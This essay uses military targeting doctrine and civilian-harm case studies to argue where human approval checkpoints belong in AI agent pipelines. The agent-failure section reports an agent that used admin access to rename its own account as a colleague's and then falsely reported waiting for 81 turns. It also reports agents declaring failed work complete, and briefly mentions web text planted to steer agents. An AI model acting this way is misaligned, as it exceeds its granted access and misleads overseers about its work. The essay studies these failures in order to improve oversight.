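# Where to put human approval in AI agent pipelines: lessons from military targeting

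## The targeting cycle and the stages of an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment form, reads the results and chooses what to do next. Its pipeline is the sequence of stages from gathering information to acting on it. People can add checkpoints where the work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects what the agent proposes. A checkpoint can go almost anywhere in the pipeline, from just after the agent has collected some facts to just before it spends money or deletes a file. Its position determines what the reviewer can see and can still prevent.

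Armed forces have long worked on where to place reviews in the decision to strike. They divide the decision into stages, and after a mistaken strike they often investigate where the error began and which reviews missed it. Those investigations can help people decide where to put human approval in an agent pipeline, provided they understand the military procedure and how closely it resembles an agent's work.

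### The six phases of targeting

The US military uses "targeting" to mean choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. A response can be bombing a target, jamming a radar or talking to a militia's leaders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes targeting in detail as a cycle of six phases. US commanders must follow the doctrine unless they judge the circumstances exceptional.

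The cycle starts with the commander's objectives and guidance. The commander states what the operation is for, which targets come first, how forces must identify a target, what they may do to it, and who else may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Staff also decide at this stage how they will measure success.

Target development comes next. Analysts usually begin with a system and work down to an object. For an enemy's fuel supply, for example, they ask which of the wells, pipelines, pumping stations, refineries and storage sites matter most and which are easiest to disrupt before they study a particular site. Each candidate has an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal material. Candidates that pass review go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if certain actions against them need further permission. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools,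 embassies and other protected places. Commands nominate the targets they want to engage in a given period from the joint and restricted lists, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons or non-lethal means to each target's weak points, discard infeasible pairings, and estimate the effects, including collateral damage (unintended harm to nearby people and property). The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution against applying an estimate to other circumstances, since a small change in the attack can alter the result.

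Then the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked draft, planners assign forces, and orders go out. By this stage, targeting staff have condensed each long folder into a short brief, and the joint commander normally hears a summary of the overall plan.

The units that receive the orders handle mission planning and execution. Because the situation changes while the orders are on their way, the units must check again that the target still serves the objective and that its recorded location is accurate. In combat assessment, the last phase, staff estimate the damage, check whether the weapon worked as expected, look for collateral harm and recommend a second attack if they think one is necessary.

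In practice the phases overlap and repeat, and staff run some steps at the same time. But the procedure has been stable, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still covers the same six phases.

### Planned targets, time-sensitive targets and the faster sequence

This cycle suits what the military calls deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put a target into a plan. They schedule some attacks for a fixed time and prepare others to carry out when the right time comes. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which were either unexpected or known but not in the current plan.

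Targets on either side of that division can also be labeled "time-sensitive." Only the joint force commander can apply this label, which marks a target so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that forces may drop other work to engage it. A mobile missile launcher is a typical case. Staff know it exists and can prepare for it well ahead, but they do not know where it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a particular time to trap an enemy. The bridge is time-sensitive even though the attack on it is planned in advance.

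For quick decisions, forces run a shorter sequence inside the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the find step, they detect something that might be a target and sort it, which can mean discarding it, adding it to the no-strike list, passing it to the slower process or continuing to look. They then fix it by confirming what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long the opportunity will last. Crews track it next; if they lose it, they usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Most of the judgement happens in the target step, where staff check the proposal against the commander's guidance and the law, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a means and obtain approval. Forces then engage the target and make a first assessment of the result.

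Speed changes the targeting process more than the list of steps suggests. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through nearly the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour about intelligence in fast targeting as in the slower kind, but accept less detail. Because time is short, they advise making as many decisions as possible beforehand, so much of the human judgement behind a fast strike is in guidance written before the target appeared.

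### Vetting and validation

Target development includes two reviews, vetting and validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate. In the U.S. Air Force version, analysts from the national intelligence agencies test the information and the reasoning behind the proposal. Validation checks whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when the military may use force. Staff repeat validation until the strike takes place or the target comes off the list.

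Suppose analysts propose a warehouse as a target because they believe it stores ammunition. Vetting checks whether it does. Validation checks whether destroying the ammunition is wanted and permitted. A real ammunition store can fail validation because the fighting has moved elsewhere or because families are sheltering next door. Validation also depends on the facts the board receives. If the warehouse actually holds grain, a board that believes it holds ammunition can reason carefully about objectives and law and still approve a disastrous strike.

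Vetting is also a weaker check than its name suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional, for use when the commander sees a high risk that analysts have mischaracterised a target or that the target serves both military and civilian purposes. They advise against vetting every target because this would overload the agencies and leave less attention for the risky cases. The commander may also strike even if the agencies express doubt. The agencies tell the commander how uncertain the facts are, but they take on none of the risk by answering.

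### The agent's loop

An agent's work follows a simpler cycle. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon, arriving before the opening session, for less than €600. Software passes the request to a language model with a list of tools the model may call, perhaps a calendar, a web search, a booking site and a payment card. The model writes a call to one of them. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or reports that it has finished.

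Over a whole task, an agent searches, interprets, decides and acts. An agent booking a trip to a conference, for example, looks up the conference and the fares. It concludes that the opening session is on Tuesday at 14:00. It picks a flight that lands at 11:00 and a hotel near the venue, and then it pays. Interpreting is the easiest step to overlook because it may produce only a sentence in the agent's working text. But if the agent took the date from last year's programme, it will book the trip for the wrong day, even if it chooses a sensible flight and fills in every form correctly.

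The four steps are a simplification, because the agent repeats the loop many times during one booking, and even a search is a kind of action, though usually a harmless one. Even so, the two procedures correspond fairly well.

| Phase of the targeting cycle | What the military staff do | Step of the agent's loop | Booking the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits | The goal from which the loop starts | The user asks for Lisbon, arrival before the opening session, under €600 |
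| Target development | Analysts build folders on candidates; vetting and validation take place | Searching and interpreting | The agent reads the conference site and the calendar and concludes that the session is on Tuesday at 14:00 |
| Capabilities analysis | Specialists compare means and estimate side effects | Interpreting and deciding | The agent compares flights and hotels by price, arrival time and cancellation terms |
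| Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves a ranked list; planners issue orders | Deciding | The agent settles on one itinerary |
| Mission planning and execution | Units recheck the target and strike | Acting | The agent enters the passenger's details and pays |
| Combat assessment | Staff gauge the results and whether to strike again | Searching again | The agent reads the confirmation and compares it with the calendar |

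Military doctrine requires a plan to stop for the commander's decision, but an agent continues past the corresponding stage unless somebody has built a checkpoint there. The row for the commander's decision doesn't show this difference.

### Three kinds of checkpoint, and the trouble with "in the loop"

An evidence check is a checkpoint where a person reviews the facts before any person or system makes a decision based on them. The travel agent would show the user the date and time it found, along with the source page, and wait for a response. The nearest military counterpart is vetting. They differ in that a commander may overrule a poor vetting result, while an evidence check pauses the pipeline until a person responds.

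At plan approval, the user reviews the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The user sees the flight, the hotel and the total price together and can send the whole plan back. Target validation and the commander's approval of the ranked list are similar checks in military targeting.

Action approval is a checkpoint immediately before one specific act, such as paying an airline €410. In targeting, this is the final go-ahead to engage. A user who sees only the payment request can catch a wrong amount or an unfamiliar company, but can't tell from it that the conference is on a different day from the flight.

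Public debate mostly uses other terms. A person is "in the loop" when the system needs human input to proceed, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. Both phrases are common in arguments about autonomous weapons. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card from a training tool for British defence projects, explains why they settle so little. Its example is a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then flies to the area, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance to the target.

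The same ambiguity arises with the travel agent. A user who approves the payment is in the loop for the purchase but not for the agent's reading of the conference programme. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of the three checkpoints, and they catch different mistakes. "On the loop" is no clearer, because supervision is useful only while the action can still be stopped. Some US strike teams rehearse diverting a missile if a civilian walks into the area after launch, but a person watching an agent send an email has no time to intervene.

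Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that force is applied to a target during execution, but the decision to use it can originate earlier, in the objectives or the target lists. A claim about human control is therefore clear only if it specifies the stage at which the person decides.

### How far the comparison goes

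Military targeting and an AI agent's work both proceed in stages that depend on one another, and every stage depends first on a clear goal. *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), a Joint Staff J7 paper by trainers who observe military headquarters, reports that staff without clear guidance develop the targets they themselves think important, which takes a lot of work and achieves little. An agent told only to find a cheap trip may likewise choose a cheap flight that lands at midnight, too late to suit the user.

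The targeting cycle and an agent's work also both pass summaries forward. The target folder becomes a brief, and the agent's searches, which may run to many pages, become a line or two in a request for approval. A reviewer can judge whether a summary is coherent but cannot tell from it what was left out. Both processes also put their least reversible acts late, which makes it tempting to put the human there too and rely on that person to catch earlier errors. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the same assumption in debates about AI tools that advise targeting staff, where people treat errors in the tools' output as minor because a human will supposedly correct them later.

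Military targeting and an AI agent's work differ greatly, most obviously because a mistaken strike can kill people. Most mistakes by an AI agent that books travel waste money and a few hours on the phone. Layers of review that make sense before a bombing could easily waste more time and money than the booking errors they prevent.

Targeting staff also face an enemy who wants them to be wrong. Analysts assessing a target routinely consider its camouflage, movement and control of radio emissions. Most of what an AI agent reads comes from people with no interest in deceiving it. This is a difference of degree, because anyone can plant text on a web page to try to steer an agent that reads it.

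The reviewers also differ between military targeting and agent pipelines. According to *DOD Law of War Policies* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the task force fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria requires the team that controls a strike, called a strike cell, to include at least an official with authority to engage, an attack controller, a strike director, a collateral damage analyst, a legal adviser and an intelligence representative. Strike cells rehearse, in some cases every week. The Joint Targeting School course lasts ten days, and staff who take it must score at least 80% in its exams. The person who approves an agent's purchase is typically alone, untrained for the task and busy with something else. Military staffs also divide the stages among different people, so someone new may notice an earlier error. With an agent, one model often handles every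 stage, and anything it misreads during the search remains in the text it later uses to plan. If trained teams miss errors under these conditions, a lone user will probably miss more, though errors in a travel booking are also much easier to spot.

The last difference is that many of an agent's acts can be undone. It can hold a seat without paying, leave an email as a draft, or edit a file that has a backup. A person can review such acts afterwards and reverse any mistakes, which targeting staff cannot do once a weapon has landed. When the agent is about to buy a non-refundable fare or send an email, any useful review has to come first, as it does in targeting.

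## Finding the stages where errors enter

Anyone deciding where to put a checkpoint needs to know where earlier work went wrong. Well-known disasters, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade or the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, show how one mistake can travel through a pipeline, but finding out how often mistakes begin at each stage requires counting them across many failures. The result depends heavily on how people classify each failure.

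### Coding a failure

The coder records, in order, the stage where the error behind the failure first appeared (the entry stage), the stages that passed it on, and the latest stage at which someone could still have stopped the harm (the last catchable stage). A checkpoint is useful between the entry stage and the last catchable stage, because any earlier there is no error to catch and any later it is too late to stop the harm.

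*Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 paper by Larry Lewis of CNA, a US nonprofit that analyses military operations, describes a good case to practise on: a US air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A US special forces team waiting for daylight had received intelligence that an attack was coming. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters. The crew followed the SUVs for about three and a half hours, while they changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, joined a pickup truck and moved away until they were about 12 km from the team. Image analysts watching the same video elsewhere gave milder descriptions and told the drone crew that children were present. But the analysts had no direct line to the team on the ground, which had to decide on the strike and did not know about the children.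 Helicopters fired on the vehicles and stopped when the pilots saw people running in the bright clothing typical of Afghan women. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

The error entered at interpretation, when the crew mistook the SUVs for enemy vehicles, and it carried through their reports and the decision to strike. The last stage at which someone could have caught it is harder to code, but the decision to strike is a better answer than the strike itself, because the pilots recognised civilians only after they had fired. By the time of that decision, there was already a report of children, which only had to reach the people deciding.

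The same form works for an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe one in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The entry stage was the decision to rename an account instead of looking Alex up in the directory. Anyone who checked the run during those 81 turns could have rescued the task, so its last catchable stage came very late, whereas the last chance to prevent the renaming came just before it happened. One run can therefore need two lines in the log, one for each harm.

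The coder then totals the cases twice, once by number of failures and once by harm. A stage's error weight is its share of either total. Suppose an AI travel agent made 20 bad bookings. In 15, it paid a €20 fee it should have declined, and in the other five it misread a date and bought a useless €600 ticket. The payment stage accounts for 75% of the failures but only 9% of the money lost. A designer who counted only failures would put the reviewer at the payment form, where the date error is hardest to see.

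It also helps to know how often each stage runs without trouble, because a busy stage will collect errors even if it is fairly safe. CNA's analysts calculate a rate by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. CNA reports that in one period in Afghanistan, this rate was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, although drones had sharp imagery and small weapons. Lewis attributed the difference to the process around the aircraft, including a complicated chain of command and units that did not share information.

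### Reviews of many strikes

CNA has the largest body of coded cases. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents, mostly from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The analysts work from investigation reports and operational data, and add press and civil-society accounts where they can. They sort the incidents by mechanism, and the main division is between misidentification and collateral damage.

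In a misidentification, forces attack civilians they believe are a military target. Sometimes they misread appearance or behaviour, as when soldiers in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. At other times they attach correct information about a real enemy to the wrong person, as when a surveillance camera loses one car and picks up another. In collateral damage, forces attack the correct target but also harm civilians nearby. Most of the collateral damage in CNA's cases was unexpected. Either nobody had seen the civilians, or the blast reached further than planned, often because something at the target also exploded.

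Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA. This surprised the military, which had assumed that it was hitting valid targets and harming people nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski blame that assumption for the failure of the protective measures that US and international forces tried between 2006 and 2008, when incidents kept rising. Those measures addressed the wrong mechanism, since a more precise bomb doesn't protect a family whose car the crew has mistaken for a militant's. From 2009 commanders changed their guidance in response to the coded incidents, and civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, though other changes in the war may explain part of the drop.

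Misidentifying a target and missing civilians are errors that enter at different stages. Misidentification usually enters while staff interpret evidence, either during target development for a planned strike or during the find and fix steps of a fast one. Later, staff may overlook civilians when they estimate collateral damage, or civilians may enter the area after the estimate. A reviewer who asks only whether this is the right target will miss the second error. AI agents make both kinds of mistake. An agent might delete the wrong folder, or delete the right one without noticing that another program depends on it.

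CNA's later summary, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), finds that most incidents involved poor knowledge of the civilian surroundings. That favours checks on the evidence, but the category is so wide that few mistaken strikes would fall outside it. It includes civilians nobody noticed, civilians mistaken for fighters, and aid work that forces failed to recognise.

The other large review, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), is a New York Times analysis of 1,311 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The newspaper obtained the assessments through information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of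 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact and spoke to survivors or witnesses.

Khan's patterns overlap, because one strike can go wrong in several ways, so the columns below do not add up to 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of credible cases in the military's records | Share of casualties in those records | Share of incidents at sites the reporters visited | Share of casualties at those sites |
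|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces mistook civilians for the enemy | 4% | – | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Forces failed to detect civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon was fired | More than half | 10% | – | – |
| The target set off a second explosion | – | Nearly a third | – | Half |

The third row shows why cases and casualties have to be counted separately. People walking into the target area were the military's biggest problem by number of cases, but a small part of it by number of casualties. Judged by cases alone, the obvious remedy is a better watch in the last seconds before impact. But second explosions caused about three times as many acknowledged casualties, and at half or more of the visited sites where they occurred, the target was something like a power station or a bomb factory, where planners could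 have expected one. The errors in those strikes entered much earlier, during the estimate of effects.

The gap between 4% and 17% in the first row is at least as important. Assessors mostly worked from the video that the strike team had used or from footage taken just afterwards. If a house had looked like a headquarters to the strike team, it could look like one to the assessors too. In a dissenting footnote to an official study, Lewis and a colleague warned that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications because it lacked troops on the ground. In one January 2017 case, staff watched 82 seconds of footage taken after a planned strike in Mosul, saw no civilians and dismissed the report. The strike had killed 16 people in three homes. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after Khan's newspaper had pursued the case for years.

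That strike is also evidence against the idea that errors come mainly from haste. At the sites the reporters visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned well in advance. But the figures from the ground come from a few dozen places that reporters could reach and where they could still find witnesses. A handful of cases could shift the percentages, so the size of the undercount is less certain than its direction.

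Khan also found that the military's forms had no boxes for the factors behind a fatal error, and that the few fields for causes or lessons were mostly empty or blacked out. Anyone running agents can easily avoid this by having the incident form record, from the start, the stage where the error entered and the last stage where it could have been caught. Otherwise, somebody would have to reconstruct both from memory months later.

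### Strikes with AI detection, and records that cannot be coded

AI tools are now used in some of these targeting stages, so a tally of errors by stage should show whether the tools change where errors enter. Shabibi (2026) tried to find this out for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation published with Airwars, which records civilian casualties. In December 2017, US forces there began using software from the Pentagon's Project Maven to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased afterwards and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

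This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from everything else that affects a campaign, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them. Sorting the strikes by whether Maven had contributed would help, but the number of AI-aided strikes is classified. Even that list would not show the stage at which an error entered. Shabibi describes a vehicle that Maven detected in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State's leader, after human observers had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, and the military rejected his claim of harm. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error entered when somebody, or some other part of the system, took it for a threat. Finding out which would require the alert, the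 messages that followed and the commander's reasons.

Sometimes the military does not seem to have such records either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who died in a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said that Maven helped identify the targets of that night's strikes, more than 85 in all. Asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one the official had meant. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's casualty assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

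Agent logs can have the same gap. Many keep the tool calls and the final answer but omit the page the agent read, or the passage in which it drew its conclusion from the page. A coder can then see that the agent booked the wrong day, but not whether the website was out of date or the agent misread it. These errors enter at different stages and need different checks.

### Where agent runs go wrong

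Agents are easier to study than strikes in one respect, because researchers can collect complete records of failed runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that required research. They looked for the decisive error in each failure, which they defined as the earliest single action that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, with the later steps adjusted to match. Three experts judged which error was decisive from the logs, which took them about 84 hours, or a little under half an hour per failure.

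Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, also from 2025, sorts failures by type. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it attributes 42% of failures to faulty specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role, 37% to agents working at cross purposes, and 21% to poor checking of the result. The figures come from more than 200 runs; *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives over 1,600 for the full dataset. The categories give only a rough idea of when errors enter, because agents can misunderstand each other at almost any point.

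Wang and colleagues (November 2026) come closest to classifying failures the way a checkpoint designer needs. For each of 95 failed runs, most of them from Zhang's collection, they recorded the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the final failure.

| Where the first fault appeared | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal, limits and permissions | 13 | 14% |
| Planning or choosing the next action | 24 | 25% |
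| Issuing and running a tool call or other operation | 34 | 36% |
| Reading a result and updating what the agent believes | 10 | 11% |
| Checking validity or progress | 9 | 9% |
| Recovering, finishing or handing over | 5 | 5% |

The largest row gives only weak support for approving actions one at a time. In 26 of those 34 runs, the error was in the agent's own understanding of the task, and only two runs involved errors in files, databases or other things outside the agent. Across all the runs, the usual problems were wrong decisions and invented facts. A person who saw only the call would often have had nothing to check it against.

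The faults also came early. At the median, the first one appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after another 67% of the run's length. In a 50-step run, that puts the mistake around step 9 and leaves more than 30 steps to notice it before the symptom appears. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

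These results should be treated with caution because a language model, Claude, coded the runs, with one instance reading each, and because the runs come from older public collections. The rule of taking the earliest fault also pushes the median towards the start. In 37 of the 88 runs that had a human label, Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier than Zhang's experts did, so the coding did not simply reproduce the human labels.

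Newer models appear to fail later in a task, when they should be checking their work. *CLI-Universe* (2026) sorts failures on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Verification problems, such as stopping too soon or checking the work badly or not at all, made up 47% to 60% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and two other leading models. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, has a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs by declaring the job complete, and Claude Opus 5 ended 74% that way.

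Those numbers are much larger than Wang's 9% for checking, but the studies measure different things. If an agent misreads a drawing at the start and declares the part finished at the end, the error enters near the beginning, and the agent misses its last chance to catch it at the end. *EngiWorld* records how the run ended. *CLI-Universe* had a model pick the single failure most responsible, and a missing check is a natural choice when any check would have saved the run. Much of the disagreement could disappear if each study reported both the stage where the error entered and the last stage where it could have been caught. Stronger models may also make fewer early mistakes, which would make verification failures a larger share of the errors that remain.

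The result is clearer for physical tasks. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests agents that must search for hidden information and handle objects. It splits failed episodes into smaller units and assigns each a cause. Execution errors, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, accounted for 21% of units with GPT-6 Astra, 19% with Opus 5.5 and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the rest came from poor exploration or poor decisions. When given the hidden information, the models performed the same physical skills reliably.

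With agents, as with air strikes, the most frequent errors aren't necessarily the most dangerous. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) locates errors by stage in 2,790 runs of agents that search for sources and write up answers. Retrieval happens so often that its raw error count overstates its risk. Adjusted for how often each stage occurs, retrieval was fairly safe, and deciding and finalising were much riskier. Some of the rarer errors did the most damage, including missed checks, fixing on an early answer, and considering the wrong set of candidates. The last of these mostly arises during retrieval, so a stage that is safe on average can still produce one of the most damaging errors.

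### How reliably anyone can find the faulty step

All these tallies assume that a person or a model can read a failed run and identify where it went wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that this is hard. Their experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2%.

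Models have improved greatly since then, but the task is still not easy. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an experiment instead of judgement. They took failed attempts at fixing software, rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point, and the decisive step is the one that lowers this chance the most. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, its chance falls to 50% after it opens the wrong file, to 10% after it adopts a wrong diagnosis, and later to zero. The diagnosis accounts for 40 of the 60 points lost, or two-thirds of the responsibility for the failure.

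They then asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Seven of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success did not drop at all at about two-thirds of the steps the models marked. The two GPT-6 models also found a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded, while a human annotator with a software background flagged only one of the ten. But on 30 failed runs, the annotator's label matched the decisive drop just twice, and ten labels came after the agent had almost no chance left.

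The exact figures may not carry over to other systems, because the agents in this experiment used open-weight models and software repair, unlike most work, has automatic tests. Still, it is fairly clear that a designer shouldn't move a checkpoint just because one reader, human or model, has blamed step 23. It is safer to code failures by stage, which requires less precision, to have two people code each failure separately, and to treat disagreements as uncertain. If the work can be replayed safely, restarting a few serious failures from each stage boundary gives better evidence than another opinion. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per run to find exact steps, but a run has far fewer stage boundaries than steps.

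They measure the point of no return, the step after which the agent has almost no chance of saving the task by itself. The last catchable stage may come much later, because a person can often still prevent the harm by refusing to release the bad code.

### Testing what the tally suggests

The cases in a tally are rarely a fair sample. Khan and a sociologist had earlier done an on-the-ground investigation of 103 air strikes in an area of northern Iraq. She told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that they concluded one strike in five had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times what the Pentagon claimed. Official files are biased because they contain only the cases that someone reported and someone else believed. A company's complaints about its agent have the same bias, since customers notice a flight booked for the wrong day but may never notice that they overpaid for a hotel.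 The best correction is to review some runs chosen at random, including ones that appear successful.

A record of failures also hides the checks that work. In Mosul in March 2017, operators twice called off a weapon because civilians had come into view, then killed a man pushing a cart on the third attempt. Khan knew of the two aborts only because the third attempt went wrong. If the team had given up after the second, there would be no file, and so no record that the late check had worked. Agent logs should therefore keep every rejection and correction, along with the stage at which it happened. Otherwise a designer may remove a working checkpoint because it doesn't appear in the record of failures.

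Blame also tends to fall on the last person in the pipeline, because investigators usually start from the harm and work backwards. In April 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired a few seconds later. The operator made a mistake, but CNA also lists earlier ones. Planners had not set up return corridors for friendly aircraft. An early-warning plane had identified the jet as friendly, but nobody matched its report to the battery's own track, and training had not stressed that kind of comparison.

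Software that looks for faulty steps can make the same mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the problem downstream contamination, in which later steps inherit an earlier error and so look worse than the step that caused it. People can also blame an agent for a failure that arose outside the agents' work. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs in one part of Zhang's collection, a content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human labelers blamed an agent other than the one that was shut down.

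The Patriot case also has more than one plausible entry stage. The missing corridors were a planning error, the wrong classification was an interpretation error, and fixing either might have saved the pilot. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise allows for several failure-inducing steps in one agent run. A designer can account for this by calculating the error weights twice, first assigning the whole case to the earliest error, which favours early checkpoints, and then dividing it equally among all the errors that could have been decisive. If the same stage ranks first under both rules, by failures and by harm, it is a strong candidate for a checkpoint. If the top stage changes with the rule, the tally is not enough to decide the placement, and the designer should look for a point where both errors are visible and the harm can still be stopped.

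## Judging which stages carry the most moral weight

An error log can't show a bad choice that everyone carried out correctly. Suppose a commander rules before a campaign that crews may strike a low-ranking fighter even if the strike will probably kill ten civilians. Analysts identify each fighter correctly, specialists estimate the deaths accurately, and the weapons land where the crews aimed them. The log records no error at the guidance stage, although the commander's guidance led to most of the deaths.

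A designer therefore also has to judge a stage's moral weight, meaning how much it determines who may be harmed, why, and who is accountable for the harm.

### Four tests for a stage

There is no accepted scale for measuring a stage's moral weight, but most arguments about it concern four questions: whether the stage determines who is affected, whether it requires a value judgement, whether anyone can undo its result, and whether someone can fairly be held responsible for it.

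A stage carries more moral weight if a different result there would put different people at risk. When analysts conclude that ammunition is stored in one warehouse rather than another across the river, they endanger the families living beside the first. Choosing between two bombs of similar size changes much less. Some stages that look clerical also carry a lot of weight. For example, a program that checks whether two records belong to the same man can determine whose house a missile hits.

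A stage calls for a value judgement if two people could agree on every fact and still reasonably disagree about what to do. Vetting deals with facts, but validation includes value judgements, such as whether destroying a store of ammunition justifies the probable deaths of three neighbours. Many stages mix the two. For example, deciding how sure an analyst must be before calling a building military is partly a statistical question, but a lower bar means fewer missed threats and more dead civilians, and data alone can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

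Whether anyone can undo a result depends on the person it harmed as well as on the system. A bank can reverse a payment in a minute, but a tenant who missed the rent because of that payment may already have an eviction notice. An interpretation usually does no harm until someone acts on it, so the reversibility test tends to favour late checkpoints. The tests about people and values often favour earlier ones, which explains much of the dispute over where to put human approval.

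Someone can fairly answer for a stage if they had the authority to decide differently, enough information to see why they should, and enough time to use that information. A signature shows only that they had the authority. A designer can make a stage pass this test without changing the stage's job, for example by showing the reviewer the source documents. If a stage carries a lot of moral weight by the other tests but nobody can fairly answer for it, adding a signature won't help until the designer provides whatever authority, information or time is missing.

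### How the law of war divides the duties

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online law handbook from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, explains that these duties fall on those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must also make a proportionality judgement, and not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, whoever still controls the attack, including the crew, must cancel or suspend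 it, because the treaty doesn't assign this duty to anyone in particular.

Each of these duties corresponds to one of the tests. Verification determines whom the strike hits. Proportionality requires a value judgement because the treaty gives no unit or ratio for measuring what is "excessive". The duty to cancel exists because nobody can undo a strike.

The word "feasible" makes the burden vary. A planner with a week and several agencies to consult can do far more to verify a target than a pilot with thirty seconds, so in practice more of the duty falls on the planner. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, still regards the rules as clear standards of conduct and says their wording is flexible because mistakes are inevitable.

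The duty to cancel applies only once a mistake becomes apparent, and an agent pipeline that copies this duty would have the same weakness. In Uruzgan, the mistake did not become apparent in time because the report of children never reached the team deciding on the strike.

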